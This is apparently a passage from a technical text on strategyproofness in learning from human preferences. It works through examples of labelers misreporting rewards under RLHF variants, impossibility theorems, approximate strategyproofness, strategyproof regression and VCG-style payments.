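Noise in the answers makes the gains harder to measure. A labeler's utility is an average over random answers, so the developer has to estimate it by running the rule many times on fresh answers. The largest of many noisy estimates overstates the gain. If a developer tries 100 misreports whose true gain is zero and estimates each gain independently with a standard error of 0.01, the best will appear to gain about 0.025. Estimating the best misreport's gain again on fresh answers removes this bias.

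### Two counterexamples by hand

With unlimited data there is no noise, so small examples can be checked with arithmetic alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues give such an example for each of two published methods of learning from people who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes the labelers' total utility, using cautious estimates of their rewards. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler.

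In both examples the system chooses between output $a$, with features (1/2, 1/2), and output $b$, with features (3/4, 0). In the Pessimistic Social Welfare example, the first labeler's true parameters are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1). The first labeler falsely reports (1, −1), in effect claiming to dislike the second feature.

| Reward | Output $a$ | Output $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true | 0.5 | 0.75 |
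| Labeler 2, true | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are truthful | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, misreported | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the misreport | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first labeler's misreport changes the outcome from $a$ to $b$, which raises their utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second labeler's from 1/2 to 0. When comparing $a$ with $b$, the first labeler would pick $b$ 56.2% of the time if truthful, and picks it 67.9% of the time under the misreport. The developer can't detect the lie from these answers, because someone who truly preferred $b$ by 0.75 would answer the same way.

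The same example shows how a search can miss a profitable misreport. Suppose the first labeler reports (1, −$t$) and slowly increases $t$ from zero. The total for $a$ is $1 - t/2$, so the policy keeps producing $a$ until $t$ passes 1/2. A search that starts at the truthful report and follows the slope of the labeler's utility stops immediately because the slope there is zero, even though the labeler could gain 0.25 by raising $t$ past 1/2.

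For MaxMin-RLHF, the first labeler's parameter is again (1, 0) and the second's is (1/2, 1/2). Output $a$ gives each of them 1/2, while $b$ gives them 3/4 and 3/8, so the method chooses $a$, which is better for the worst-off labeler. If the first labeler reports (1, −1), their reward from $a$ appears to be 0. The method then switches to $b$, and the first labeler's utility again rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

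This calculation assumes that the policy always produces the same output. If the policy can mix outputs, reporting (1, −1) makes the method produce $a$ with probability 3/7, and the labeler gets 9/14, or about 0.64. The labeler does better by reporting (1/2, −1/2). They then appear to be no better off than the second labeler under any mixture, so the method always produces $b$ and they get the full 3/4. Exaggerating helps a labeler under a rule that adds up rewards, but under MaxMin-RLHF a labeler can also gain by appearing badly off, so a developer who tested only exaggerated preferences would underestimate the gain.

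The MaxMin example depends on the level of the rewards, which comparisons of $a$ with $b$ can't reveal. Adding a third output with features (0, 0) solves this, because comparing it with $a$ and $b$ reveals both weights. The method never chooses this output, since its reward is zero for everyone.

### One labeler against the rest

Kleine Buening and colleagues also ask how much damage a single strategic labeler can do to Pessimistic Social Welfare. Let $B$ be the maximum length of a true reward parameter, $L$ the maximum length of a feature vector, and $\eta$ a small positive constant. The two outputs have features

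$$\phi(a) = \left(\sqrt{L^2-2\eta^2},\,0,\,0\right), \qquad \phi(b) = \left(0,\,\eta,\,\sqrt{L^2-\eta^2}\right).$$

The first labeler's true parameter is $(0, 1, 0)$, and each of the other $k-1$ labelers has $(B/(k-1), 0, 0)$. All of them give zero weight to the third feature, which is large for $b$. The first labeler misreports $(0, 0, B)$, which puts all the weight on that feature.

Suppose there are five labelers, with $B = L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$. Output $a$ is worth about 0.25 to each of the other four and nothing to the first labeler, who gets 0.01 from $b$. Under truthful reports, $a$ totals 0.9999 and $b$ totals 0.01. After the misreport, $b$ totals 0.99995 and wins. The first labeler gains 0.01 and the others each lose about 0.25, so a misreport can harm the other labelers far more than it benefits the one who makes it.

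The margin of victory is only 0.00005, so with a realistic amount of data, estimation error could easily reverse the result. But a misreport can have any length, so the labeler can report (0, 0, 2) instead, which gives $b$ a lead of about 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that welfare can fall from nearly $BL$ to nearly zero. But they define social welfare as the average of the labelers' utilities, and their proof uses the sum. With $k$ labelers, the average falls by only about $BL/k$, which for $BL = 1$ is 0.2 with five labelers and 0.001 with a thousand. This is still about 99% of the welfare attainable in the example, but it is not the near-maximal loss stated in the proposition.

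Most of that claim holds in a modified example. If every other labeler has the parameter $(B, 0, 0)$ and the first labeler reports $(0, 0, kB)$, the reported total for $b$ is about $kBL$, against $(k-1)BL$ for $a$, and average welfare falls by about $BL(k-1)/k$. This requires a rule that accepts a reported parameter $k$ times as long as any true one. A developer can block this misreport by capping every estimated parameter at length $B$, but the original example would still work.

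### Penalties and profitable exaggeration

The tests above ran both methods without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Sun and colleagues study rules that include this penalty. The rules maximize the groups' total value, weighted by group size, minus a penalty from a broad family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They assume that the trained model gives every output some positive probability, and they do not consider lies about group size.

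Without payments, they find that truthful reporting is optimal for a group that values every output equally, because no misreport can make it better off. If a group assigns at least two different rewards and all of them are positive, some misreport makes it strictly better off whatever the other groups report. To gain, the group lowers its reported reward for the output it likes least. If its rewards must sum to 1, it also raises its reported reward for its favourite to compensate.

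With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, a short calculation shows why this works. Let $p(x)$ be the trained model's probability of producing output $x$, and $\bar r_i$ the average true reward that group $i$ gets from the model. If the group slightly raises its reported reward for $x$, its true average reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{w_i}{\lambda}\,p(x)\,\big(r_i(x)-\bar r_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the group's size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The rate is negative for outputs that the group likes less than average and positive for those it likes more. The least-liked output is always below average and the favourite always above it, so the group knows which way to lie without knowing anything about the others.

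For example, suppose two groups of five people disagree about three outputs that the reference model produces equally often, and $\lambda$ is 1. The first group's rewards for the outputs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If both groups are truthful, every member gets an average reward of 0.338. If the first group instead reports 0.7, 0.3 and 0, its members get 0.437 and the second group's members get 0.246.

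A second theorem, which requires the penalty to be smooth and strongly convex, covers groups whose lowest reward is already zero and so can't be lowered. Sun and colleagues define a function that estimates how the group's value responds to changes in each reported reward. They show that truth-telling is not optimal if this function is nonzero for some output, and they argue that this is highly likely. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty and a maximum reward of 1, however, a group that gives every output either 0 or 1 has no room to exaggerate, so telling the truth is its best option. Such exceptions don't make the rules strategyproof, because a strategyproof rule must make truth-telling optimal for every possible group.

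### When labelers answer deterministically

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that standard RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as answers become deterministic, which seems to contradict these results. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, data are unlimited, nobody is exactly indifferent, and training and deployment involve the same mix of questions. Each question offers two options, and the deployed model picks one with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by its fitted parameter.

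Under these assumptions, the fitted model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws a labeler at random and follows that labeler's answer. If labelers answer deterministically, the lottery is strategyproof, because a labeler's answer matters only when the lottery draws them, and then the truthful answer gets them the option they prefer.

For noisy answers, the paper proves that the more a labeler exaggerates, the better off they are, so there is no best report. Its formulas also limit the gain. If a labeler supplies a share $s$ of the answers to every question and prefers one option by $\Delta$ on one of them, exaggerating gains them at most $s\Delta/(1+e^{\Delta})$ on that question, which never exceeds $0.278s$. With 100 equally weighted labelers, the gain is at most about 0.0028 per question, so a rule that is not strategyproof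 can still have a small ε.

The paper bounds the distance from the strategyproof limit in a different way. It summarizes a model by its *impact*, a vector that records how far the model's choices move each feature on average compared with choosing at random. The distance between the actual impact and its deterministic limit is at most

$$A\sum_{i} s_i\,e^{-\gamma m_i},$$

where $A$ is the average length of the feature difference between two options, $s_i$ is labeler $i$'s share of the answers, and $m_i$ is the smallest reward gap that labeler $i$ has on any deployment question. The precision $\gamma$ multiplies all reward gaps before labelers answer, so a high value means nearly deterministic answers. If every $m_i$ is 0.5, the bound is $0.61A$ at a precision of 1 and $0.007A$ at a precision of 10. No two impacts can be more than $A$ apart, so the first figure says little. One question on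 which a labeler is nearly indifferent is enough to make that labeler's term large, even though the labeler hardly cares about the answer.

The paper reconciles its result with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues by pointing out that deterministic labelers can't exaggerate the strength of a preference. The difference between the deployed systems seems at least as important. The lottery result holds only if the model keeps choosing at random between two options, whereas the policies in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples always produce the output with the highest total. Even deterministic labelers can manipulate such a policy by exploiting the implicit Borda count in pooled training, which Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with identifying.

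Suppose two labelers rank four outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each labeler compares all six pairs once. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the outputs by their wins, so A comes first with 8 and B second with 7. If the third labeler answers as if the ranking were B, C, D, A, then A drops to 6 wins and B comes first with 7. A policy that always produces the top-ranked output switches from A to B, the third labeler's favorite. Under the lottery, the same misreport would hurt the third labeler, because whenever the system had to choose between A and D and drew that labeler, it would produce D, the labeler's least favorite.

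Real systems lie between the two. If there are two options and the reference model produces them equally often, a penalty strength of $\lambda = 1$ gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities that the lottery result requires. A weaker penalty pushes the policy towards the output with the highest fitted reward. Developers who optimize hard against the fitted reward should therefore find little reassurance in the deterministic limit.

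### Experiments with language models

Sun and colleagues tested misreports on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 language model. Each task had two groups, and a reward model represented each group's preferences. In the first task, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a humorous one. In the second, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries of high overall quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

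Running full preference training for every possible report would have taken a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues trained one model on each reward and blended these models into a set of candidates. For each combination of reports, they picked the candidate with the highest penalized total. This made the search feasible, but they measured only the gain from misreporting available within that set.

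They tried two kinds of lie. In the first, a group overstated its size by a factor α. In the second, it reported the reward $\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2$, where $r_1$ is its own reward and $r_2$ is the other group's, so a group that chose β above 1 opposed what the other group wanted. If the groups are equally large, β = 2 removes the other group's preferences from the total, since $2r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2$ sum to $2r_1$. Raising α or β increased the value that the lying group got from the model.

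The appendix gives figures for three groups that value helpfulness, harmlessness and humor respectively, using previously published scores of trained models. In each case, the helpfulness group misreports its preferences and the others report truthfully. A group's value is its size times its average reward, which is between 0 and 1.

| True group sizes | Misreport | Group's value: truth → lie | Total value of all groups: truth → lie |
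|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | α = 1.5 | 2.66 → 3.00 | 3.08 → 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | α = 1.5 | 1.05 → 1.05 | 6.94 → 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | α = 2 | 1.05 → 3.54 | 6.94 → 4.68 |
| 4, 5, 3 | α = 3 | 1.05 → 4.00 | 6.94 → 4.00 |
| 3, 1, 4 | β = 1.5 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 5.37 → 5.37 |
| 3, 1, 4 | β = 2 | 0.79 → 2.66 | 5.37 → 3.54 |
| 3, 1, 4 | β = 3 | 0.79 → 3.00 | 5.37 → 3.00 |

With sizes 4, 5 and 3, a group that overstates its size by half (α = 1.5) gains nothing, but a group that reports double its size gets more than three times the value. A developer who tested only up to α = 1.5 would wrongly conclude that the group has no reason to lie. The jumps in value probably come from the small number of candidate models, since a lie has no effect until it is large enough to make a different candidate win.

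Sun and colleagues also simulated 100,000 random games with five groups and ten outputs. One group moved some of its reported reward from its least-liked output to its favourite. Moving 0.001 raised the group's value by 0.0011 on average, and moving 0.1 raised it by 0.018. Their proposed payment rule removed the advantage of lying in all of these tests.

### Estimating ε from sampled preferences

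The simulated games suggest a general way to estimate ε. A developer draws many sets of preferences from a distribution, searches for the best misreport in each, and reports the average or largest gain. Researchers who train auctions as neural networks do this during training. An and Du describe an inner loop that adjusts the misreport to increase the participant's utility and an outer loop that adjusts the mechanism to reduce the gain from misreporting.

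The average gain from misreporting can be far below the worst case. In the earlier example, three colleagues set an assistant's caution by taking the mean of their reports, and the largest possible gain was 2.22. If the settings they want are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the average gain from the best misreport is only 0.65. The largest gain in a sample is a better estimate of the worst case, but it is still unreliable. Only about one draw in 750 allows a gain above 2, so a sample of 100 has roughly a one-in-eight chance of including one.

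A sample can support a claim about how common large gains are. If the largest gain in $N$ independent draws is below a threshold fixed in advance, then with 95% confidence at most about $3/N$ of all cases exceed that threshold, or about 0.3% for 1,000 draws. This can be useful for comparing two learning rules, but it can't establish ε-strategyproofness, which requires the gain to be at most ε in every case.

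The figure also depends on the distribution, which the developer has to guess. If the developer estimates it from past answers and labelers were already misreporting, the sample will contain the preferences they pretended to have. If the developer draws the other labelers' answers from the same distribution, the sample will rarely include datasets in which one labeler is decisive. This is why the average gain in the earlier vote among 11 labelers was well below the worst case.

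Even within a sampled case, the search may miss the best misreport. An and Du warn that a weak search understates the gain, so a mechanism can look truthful in training and then fail against a stronger search. More starting points and longer searches help, but the estimate still covers only the kinds of misreports the search can find. Trying every report on a grid is possible only with few features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes language-model responses with 15 features, and ten values for each would make $10^{15}$ reports to test.

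A worst-case bound avoids these problems because it comes from a proof about the rule. An and Du report early work on certifying neural-network auctions after training, but so far only in restricted settings. A developer who wants a guarantee for a learning rule usually has to choose one simple enough to analyse.

### Evidence about people

The counterexamples and experiments above show that labelers could gain by misreporting, but they don't show how often labelers do it. Kleine Buening and colleagues used hypothetical strategic labelers, and Sun and colleagues represented groups with reward models whose outputs they altered. Neither study measured people trying to steer a model with insincere feedback. The Zara store managers who inflated their requests for popular items show that people misreport when they understand the system and care about the result, but an anonymous rater may do neither.

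Deliberate misreporting is hard to measure because platforms mostly look for carelessness. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies feedback from ordinary users, such as ChatGPT users who are sometimes shown two responses and click on the better one. A company can't check these choices against known correct answers because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users should choose each about half the time.

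The method gives each user an attentiveness score between 0 and 1 and discards the answers of users with low scores. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 60% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time scores 1 and a user who picks it 50% of the time scores 0. A user who exaggerates and picks it 80% of the time also scores 1, so the filter keeps their answers. Users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style look careless, so the filter removes them. The simplest version of the score doesn't depend on the prompts' topics, so it can't identify a user who answers honestly except on one political subject.

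A direct test would compare the same people's answers when they believe the answers will train a model and when they believe the answers won't. More one-sided answers in the first case would suggest strategic exaggeration, although people might just be taking more care. The developer could then run the learning rule on both sets of answers and measure how much the resulting policies differ.

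## What exact strategyproofness costs

Noise is only one obstacle to exact strategyproofness. Even if a developer collects enough answers to determine every labeler's reported reward parameter exactly, a strategyproof rule can serve the labelers poorly. For example, a rule that always produces the same output is strategyproof but ignores what the labelers want. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that in the worst case, a strategyproof rule must perform $k$ times worse than the best policy in social welfare, the average of the labelers' true utilities, where $k$ is the number of labelers. Their proof turns the learning rule into a voting rule and then applies two theorems from the 1970s.

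### Voting rules and lotteries

A voting rule takes a ranking of the options from each voter and returns one option. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if voters can submit any ranking and at least three options can win, every strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the winner is always one fixed voter's favourite among the options that can win. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a voter can misreport only by voting for the option they like less.

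Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance, assuming that each voter wants the highest possible expected utility. He showed that a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over one-person rules and two-option rules. A *one-person rule* depends only on the ballot of a single fixed voter. A *two-option rule* can depend on everyone's ballots but always returns one of two fixed options. For example, a designer could toss a coin, then return a randomly drawn voter's favourite on heads and hold a majority vote between two randomly drawn options on tails. This is strategyproof because the ballots don't affect the random choices, and truth-telling is optimal whatever those choices are.

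### From a learning rule to a voting rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues start with a strategyproof learning rule whose policy never randomizes. They consider a task with one input and $m$ outputs, and give each output its own feature, so a labeler's weights are their rewards for the outputs.

They then turn each ranking into a set of rewards. The favourite gets 1, the second choice gets $1-\delta$ for some small positive $\delta$, and the output in place $j$, from third place down, gets $\delta(m-j)$. With $m = 6$ outputs and $\delta = 0.01$, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. This gives a voting rule that converts every ballot into rewards and declares the learning rule's output on those rewards the winner. The voting rule is strategyproof because a voter who gained from a false ranking would correspond to a labeler who gained from false rewards.

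Suppose the learning rule's suboptimality, the gap between its social welfare and the best attainable, always stays below $(k-1)/k$ by some fixed margin. If all voters submit the same ranking, the winner must be their first or second choice, because any other output gives every voter almost no utility and would leave average welfare nearly 1 below the best attainable. With at least four outputs, at least three must be able to win. If only two could, voters might all rank two other outputs on top, and one of those would have to win, which is a contradiction. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the voting rule is then a dictatorship.

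But a dictatorship can lose more than the assumption allows. Let the dictator rank $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second, while everyone else ranks $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last. The rule produces $a_1$, with an average welfare of $1/k$, although $a_2$ has an average of $(k-\delta)/k$. The gap approaches $(k-1)/k$ as $\delta$ shrinks, so the assumption was false. Writing $W$ for social welfare, $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi^*$ for the best one, every strategyproof rule therefore has worst cases that come arbitrarily close to

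$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) = \frac{k-1}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} = \frac1k.$$

The proof in the preprint assumes at least four labelers at the step about unanimous rankings, but that step needs four outputs and only two labelers.

The loss can occur even when the dictator has ordinary tastes. Suppose five departments share a model, and each has its own favourite style, which it values at 1 and the others value at 0. All five value a sixth style, a compromise, at 0.99. The compromise gives an average welfare of 0.99. A dictatorship chooses the dictator's favourite, which gives an average of 0.2. That is 0.79 lower, and only about 20% of the optimum.

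### Drawing a labeler at random

Few developers would let one labeler decide everything. A fairer rule, *random dictatorship*, draws a labeler at random and produces that labeler's favourite output. Standard RLHF approaches this lottery on two-option questions when labelers answer deterministically. Random dictatorship extends it to any number of outputs and is strategyproof for the same reason as in the two-option case.

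If no reward is negative, random dictatorship always secures at least $1/k$ of the best attainable welfare. The rule draws labeler $i$ with probability $1/k$, and that labeler then gets at least as much as they would from $\pi^*$, while the others get at least zero. Expected average welfare is therefore at least

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \frac1k \max_\pi J_i(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac1k\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k J_i(\pi^*) \;=\; \frac1k\,W(\pi^*).$$

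No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a larger share. In the five-department example, random dictatorship again gives an average welfare of 0.2, because the compromise is nobody's favourite. It also means that a user who asks the same question twice may get answers in two different styles.

The guarantee fails when rewards can be negative. Suppose each department values the others' favourites at −1, and everyone values the compromise at 0.1. Random dictatorship then gives an average of −0.6, and the compromise gives 0.1.

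The ratio of $1/k$ also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Adding 1 to every reward in the original example raises the ratio from 20% to 60%. The loss remains 0.79, so it is the safer number to quote.

Neither number describes a typical case. If nine of ten labelers value output A at 1 and B at 0, and the tenth values them the other way around, random dictatorship produces A 90% of the time. Average welfare is then 0.82, compared with a maximum of 0.9. The welfare loss is largest when labelers have different favourites but would all be nearly as happy with the same compromise. This situation is probably common among departments that share a tool.

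### Does the bound hold for random policies?

Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's lottery theorem to extend the bound to policies that randomize. The preprint's argument for this case has two gaps.

One gap comes from assigning a single set of rewards to each ranking. This matters only if the policy randomizes, because labelers who share a ranking agree on which of two outputs is better but can disagree on which of two lotteries is better. For example, a labeler with rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0 would take their second choice for certain over an even chance of their first or third, while one with rewards of 1, 0.01 and 0 would do the opposite. Gibbard's theorem for voting rules that use rankings requires truth-telling to be optimal under every set of rewards that fits the ranking, but the converted voting rule guarantees this for only one.

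Applying a theorem directly to the learning rule, without converting rankings, avoids this problem. Gibbard's 1978 version allows any kind of message, as long as the number of possible messages is finite and every participant, whatever their rewards, has a dominant choice among them. A learning rule that caps the reported weights and rounds them to a fixed number of digits meets these conditions if it is strategyproof for every true parameter, including those that fall between the rounded values. Any rule that runs on a computer has to round in some such way, so this version covers the practical cases.

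Aanund Hylland (1980) proved that, even with infinitely many possible reports, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must be a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances of drawing each labeler. A rule respects unanimity if it always produces an output that everyone ranks first when there is one. A learning rule could come fairly close to the optimum without always doing this, so Hylland's theorem settles the infinite case only for rules that respect unanimity.

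The other gap is that the preprint treats every one-person rule as a dictatorship that produces the labeler's favourite, but Gibbard's theorem allows others. Suppose a rule draws a labeler at random and produces either of their top two outputs with equal probability. The labeler's expected reward is the average of their rewards for the two outputs they name, so naming their true top two is optimal and the rule is strategyproof. With the five departments, this rule produces the compromise half the time and reaches an average welfare of 0.595. Even with a thousand departments, it would get about half of the optimum. The preprint's worst case has the same structure, with a different favourite for each labeler and a shared second choice, so that case can't establish a bound of $1/k$ for random policies.

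A different example repairs the argument. Each of the five labelers values 100 outputs at 1 and all others at 0. Exactly one output is on all five lists, and no other output is on more than one. There are then 496 outputs, and producing the shared one gives everyone a reward of 1. A one-person rule uses only one list, which doesn't identify the shared output. If outputs are assigned to these roles at random, such a rule finds the shared output at most 1% of the time, and a two-option rule does so at most 0.4% of the time. At most one labeler values any other output. Average welfare is therefore at most $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.208$, and for at least one assignment, welfare is no higher than this average. With longer lists the limit approaches 0.2, so the bound of $1/k$ holds for every rule that Gibbard's theorem covers.

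The repaired argument needs many more outputs than labelers, and this requirement can't be dropped. Choosing one of $m$ outputs at random, without consulting labelers, is strategyproof and achieves at least $1/m$ of the optimum when rewards are non-negative. With 100 labelers and five outputs, that is 20%, well above the 1% the bound would allow. A language model can produce practically unlimited outputs, but the example also gives each output its own feature. If a few features describe all the outputs, labelers can't hold every possible combination of preferences, and the theorem may not apply.

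### Allowing a small gain

The theorem applies only when ε is exactly zero and there are no payments, which would let a designer charge labelers for their influence. Eleanor Birrell and Rafael Pass showed in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (2011) that randomized, approximately strategyproof rules can approximate any deterministic voting rule.

A simple rule shows how much a small ε allows. Suppose 10,000 labelers report rewards between 0 and 1 for each of 20 outputs. The developer adds up the rewards for each output, adds an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1,000 to each total, and chooses the output with the highest result. One labeler can move each total by at most 1, so a misreport can change the winner only if the top two results are less than 2 apart. The chance that a given output trails the best of the others by less than 2 is at most 2 in 1,000, so the chance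 that any of the 20 does is at most 0.04. A change of winner is worth at most 1 to a labeler, so the rule is 0.04-strategyproof.

The winner's true total is at most 1,000 below the highest total, so average welfare is within 0.1 of the optimum. With the same numbers of labelers and outputs, random dictatorship can fall about 0.94 short of the optimum. This happens, for example, if the labelers split evenly between 19 favourites and all value the same second choice at 0.99.

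A wider range of random numbers would lower ε but increase the possible loss. If the range is $T$, the bound on ε is $2m/T$ and the bound on the loss is $T/k$, so their product is always $2m/k$. With 10,000 labelers ($k$) and 20 outputs ($m$), the product is 0.004, so both bounds can be small. With five departments as the labelers and the same 20 outputs, it is 8, so at least one bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, and the method doesn't help. The drawbacks of exact strategyproofness are therefore easiest to avoid with many labelers, when each has little influence anyway.

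### Regression and restricted preferences

The theorem also assumes that labelers can hold any preferences over the outputs. When preferences are single-peaked along a scale, the median is strategyproof without being a dictatorship. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median rule relies on a different restriction, which is that the available policies can set the average of each feature independently within some range.

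Research on regression shows how much restricting participants' preferences can reduce the loss in accuracy from strategyproofness. When each participant wants an accurate prediction only at their own single data point, their preferences over that prediction are single-peaked. The designer wants a low total squared error, which ordinary least squares minimizes if everyone is truthful. The loss is measured by the ratio of a rule's squared error to this minimum. Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, but the best known guarantee for deterministic rules was $n$, the number of participants, so the best achievable ratio for a thousand participants could have been anywhere between 2 and 1,000.

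Huang, Pan and colleagues closed this gap in September 2026 in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*. They found a deterministic strategyproof rule with a ratio of at most $d+1$, where $d$ is the number of coefficients in the model, however many people take part. They also proved that no such rule, or lottery over such rules, can guarantee a lower ratio.

With one coefficient, the model predicts the same number for everyone and the rule is the median. If 51 people have the label 0 and 50 have the label 1, the median is 0 and the total squared error is 50. The mean has an error of 25.25, so the ratio is 1.98, just under the limit of 2.

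With more coefficients, the rule minimizes a weighted sum of absolute errors. Chen and colleagues had already shown that weighted absolute-error fitting is strategyproof, even against coalitions, if the weights don't depend on the reports. Huang and colleagues weight each observation by the square root of its *leverage*, which measures how much a change in its label changes the least-squares prediction at that point. For a line fitted through points at −1, 0 and 1, the leverages are 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6, so the outer points get more weight.

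The proof splits the vector of errors into a part that depends on the coefficients and a part that doesn't. The squared length of the fixed part is at most the least-squares error. The length of the other part is at most the weighted sum of absolute errors, which the rule minimizes, so this sum is no larger than it would be under least squares. Because the leverages add up to $d$, the sum under least squares is at most $\sqrt d$ times the length of the least-squares error vector. Adding the squared lengths of the two parts therefore gives a total squared error of at most $d+1$ times the minimum. In their statement on AI use, Huang and colleagues credit ChatGPT with deriving this guarantee, but the proof is short enough to check by hand.

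Randomizing can reduce the cost much further if truth-telling only has to be optimal on average over the rule's own random draws. For participants who want to minimize their expected absolute error, the best possible ratio is

$$2-\frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil+1},$$

where $\lceil d/2\rceil$ is half of $d$, rounded up.

| Coefficients $d$ | Deterministic rules | Truthful on average, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
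| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

The rule that achieves this draws about $d/2$ participants, fits their reports exactly, and uses the remaining degrees of freedom to minimize squared error over everyone. With one coefficient, it returns the mean half the time and a randomly drawn report the other half. In the earlier vote on caution among three colleagues, Ruth wants 2, Omar wants 4 and Jan wants 6. If Jan reports 10, the mean moves 1.33 closer to 6. The rule uses the mean half the time, so this reduces the expected distance from 6 by 0.67. But the rule also has a one-in-six chance of drawing Jan's report, which would make the setting 4 too high. That adds 0.67 to the expected distance, so Jan gains nothing by exaggerating.

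This balance depends on how Jan values errors. If Jan wants to minimize expected squared error instead, reporting 7.5 lowers it from 5.33 to 4.83, so the same rule is no longer strategyproof. Huang and colleagues prove that for squared error the best possible ratio returns to $d+1$, and randomizing doesn't help in the worst case. A developer who relies on truthfulness in expectation therefore has to know both what participants want and how they weigh large errors. Deterministic rules avoid this problem, because a participant with single-peaked preferences prefers the nearer of two predictions on the same side of their label, however they weigh the errors.

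These ratios do not carry over to preference training, where labelers usually care about the system's outputs for other people too. Even for regression, $d+1$ is a weak guarantee if the model has thousands of coefficients. There is some evidence, though, that strategyproof methods make people more honest. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study of regression by Perote and colleagues (2015), in which participants misreported more under ordinary least squares than under a strategyproof method of fitting a line.

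## Making truth-telling optimal with payments or earned weight

The theorems on strategyproof voting assume that a rule can only choose an outcome. If it can also charge the labelers, it can maximize their total utility and still make truth-telling a dominant strategy. Where charging is impractical, a platform may be able to give accurate labelers more influence over later rounds of training instead.

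### Charging for the loss to others

The standard payment scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others. This charge is the others' total reported value for the outcome that would have been chosen without that participant, minus their total reported value for the actual outcome. The second-price auction is a special case in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, because that bidder would otherwise have received the item.

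In the earlier example, one labeler values outputs $a$ and $b$ at 0.5 and 0.75, and another values them at 0.5 and 0. If both are truthful, $a$ wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. The second labeler would have chosen $a$ anyway, so the first labeler causes them no loss, pays nothing and has a utility of 0.5. If the first labeler lies and makes $b$ win, the second labeler loses 0.5. The first labeler then pays 0.5 for an output they value at 0.75 and has a utility of only 0.25.

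Honest participants may have to pay too. Without the second labeler, $b$ would have won and given the first labeler 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the second labeler pays 0.25 despite reporting truthfully.

Payments also remove the welfare loss in the earlier example of five departments, each of which valued its own favourite style at 1, the other favourites at 0 and a shared compromise at 0.99. A deterministic strategyproof rule without payments could give an average welfare of 0.2. VCG chooses the compromise, which gives an average of 0.99. Nobody pays anything, because VCG would still choose the compromise if any one department were left out. A department that lied to get its own favourite would gain 0.01 in value and pay 3.96.

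### Payments for penalized training

The basic VCG formula leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Sun and colleagues use a generalization called the *affine maximizer* payment, which treats the penalty like the interests of one more participant. Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the average reward that a member of group $i$ gets from policy $\pi$, $w_i$ the group's size and $D(\pi)$ the penalty. Leaving group $i$ out of the training objective gives

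$$\mathrm{ASW}_{-i}(\pi) = \sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi),$$

where ASW stands for affine social welfare. If $\pi$ is the policy trained on everyone's reports and $\pi_{-i}$ the policy trained without group $i$, the group pays

$$p_i = \mathrm{ASW}_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - \mathrm{ASW}_{-i}(\pi).$$

To see why truth-telling is dominant, subtract this payment from the group's value:

$$u_i = \big[\,w_i v_i(\pi) + \mathrm{ASW}_{-i}(\pi)\,\big] - \mathrm{ASW}_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

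The last term depends only on the other groups' reports, so group $i$ can't change it. The bracket is the full training objective, evaluated at group $i$'s true rewards and size. If the group reports truthfully, training maximizes this quantity, so the policy resulting from a false report can't score higher on it. This holds whether or not the other groups are honest, and it covers lies about group size as well as rewards.

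Payments are never negative, because $\pi_{-i}$ maximizes $\mathrm{ASW}_{-i}$. A truthful group also ends up at least as well off as if the provider had trained the model without it.

In an earlier example, two groups of five people disagreed about three outputs, and one group gained by reporting rewards of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength 1, the payments reverse this:

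| Report | Group's value | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1.69 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Exaggerated | 2.19 | 0.98 | 1.21 |

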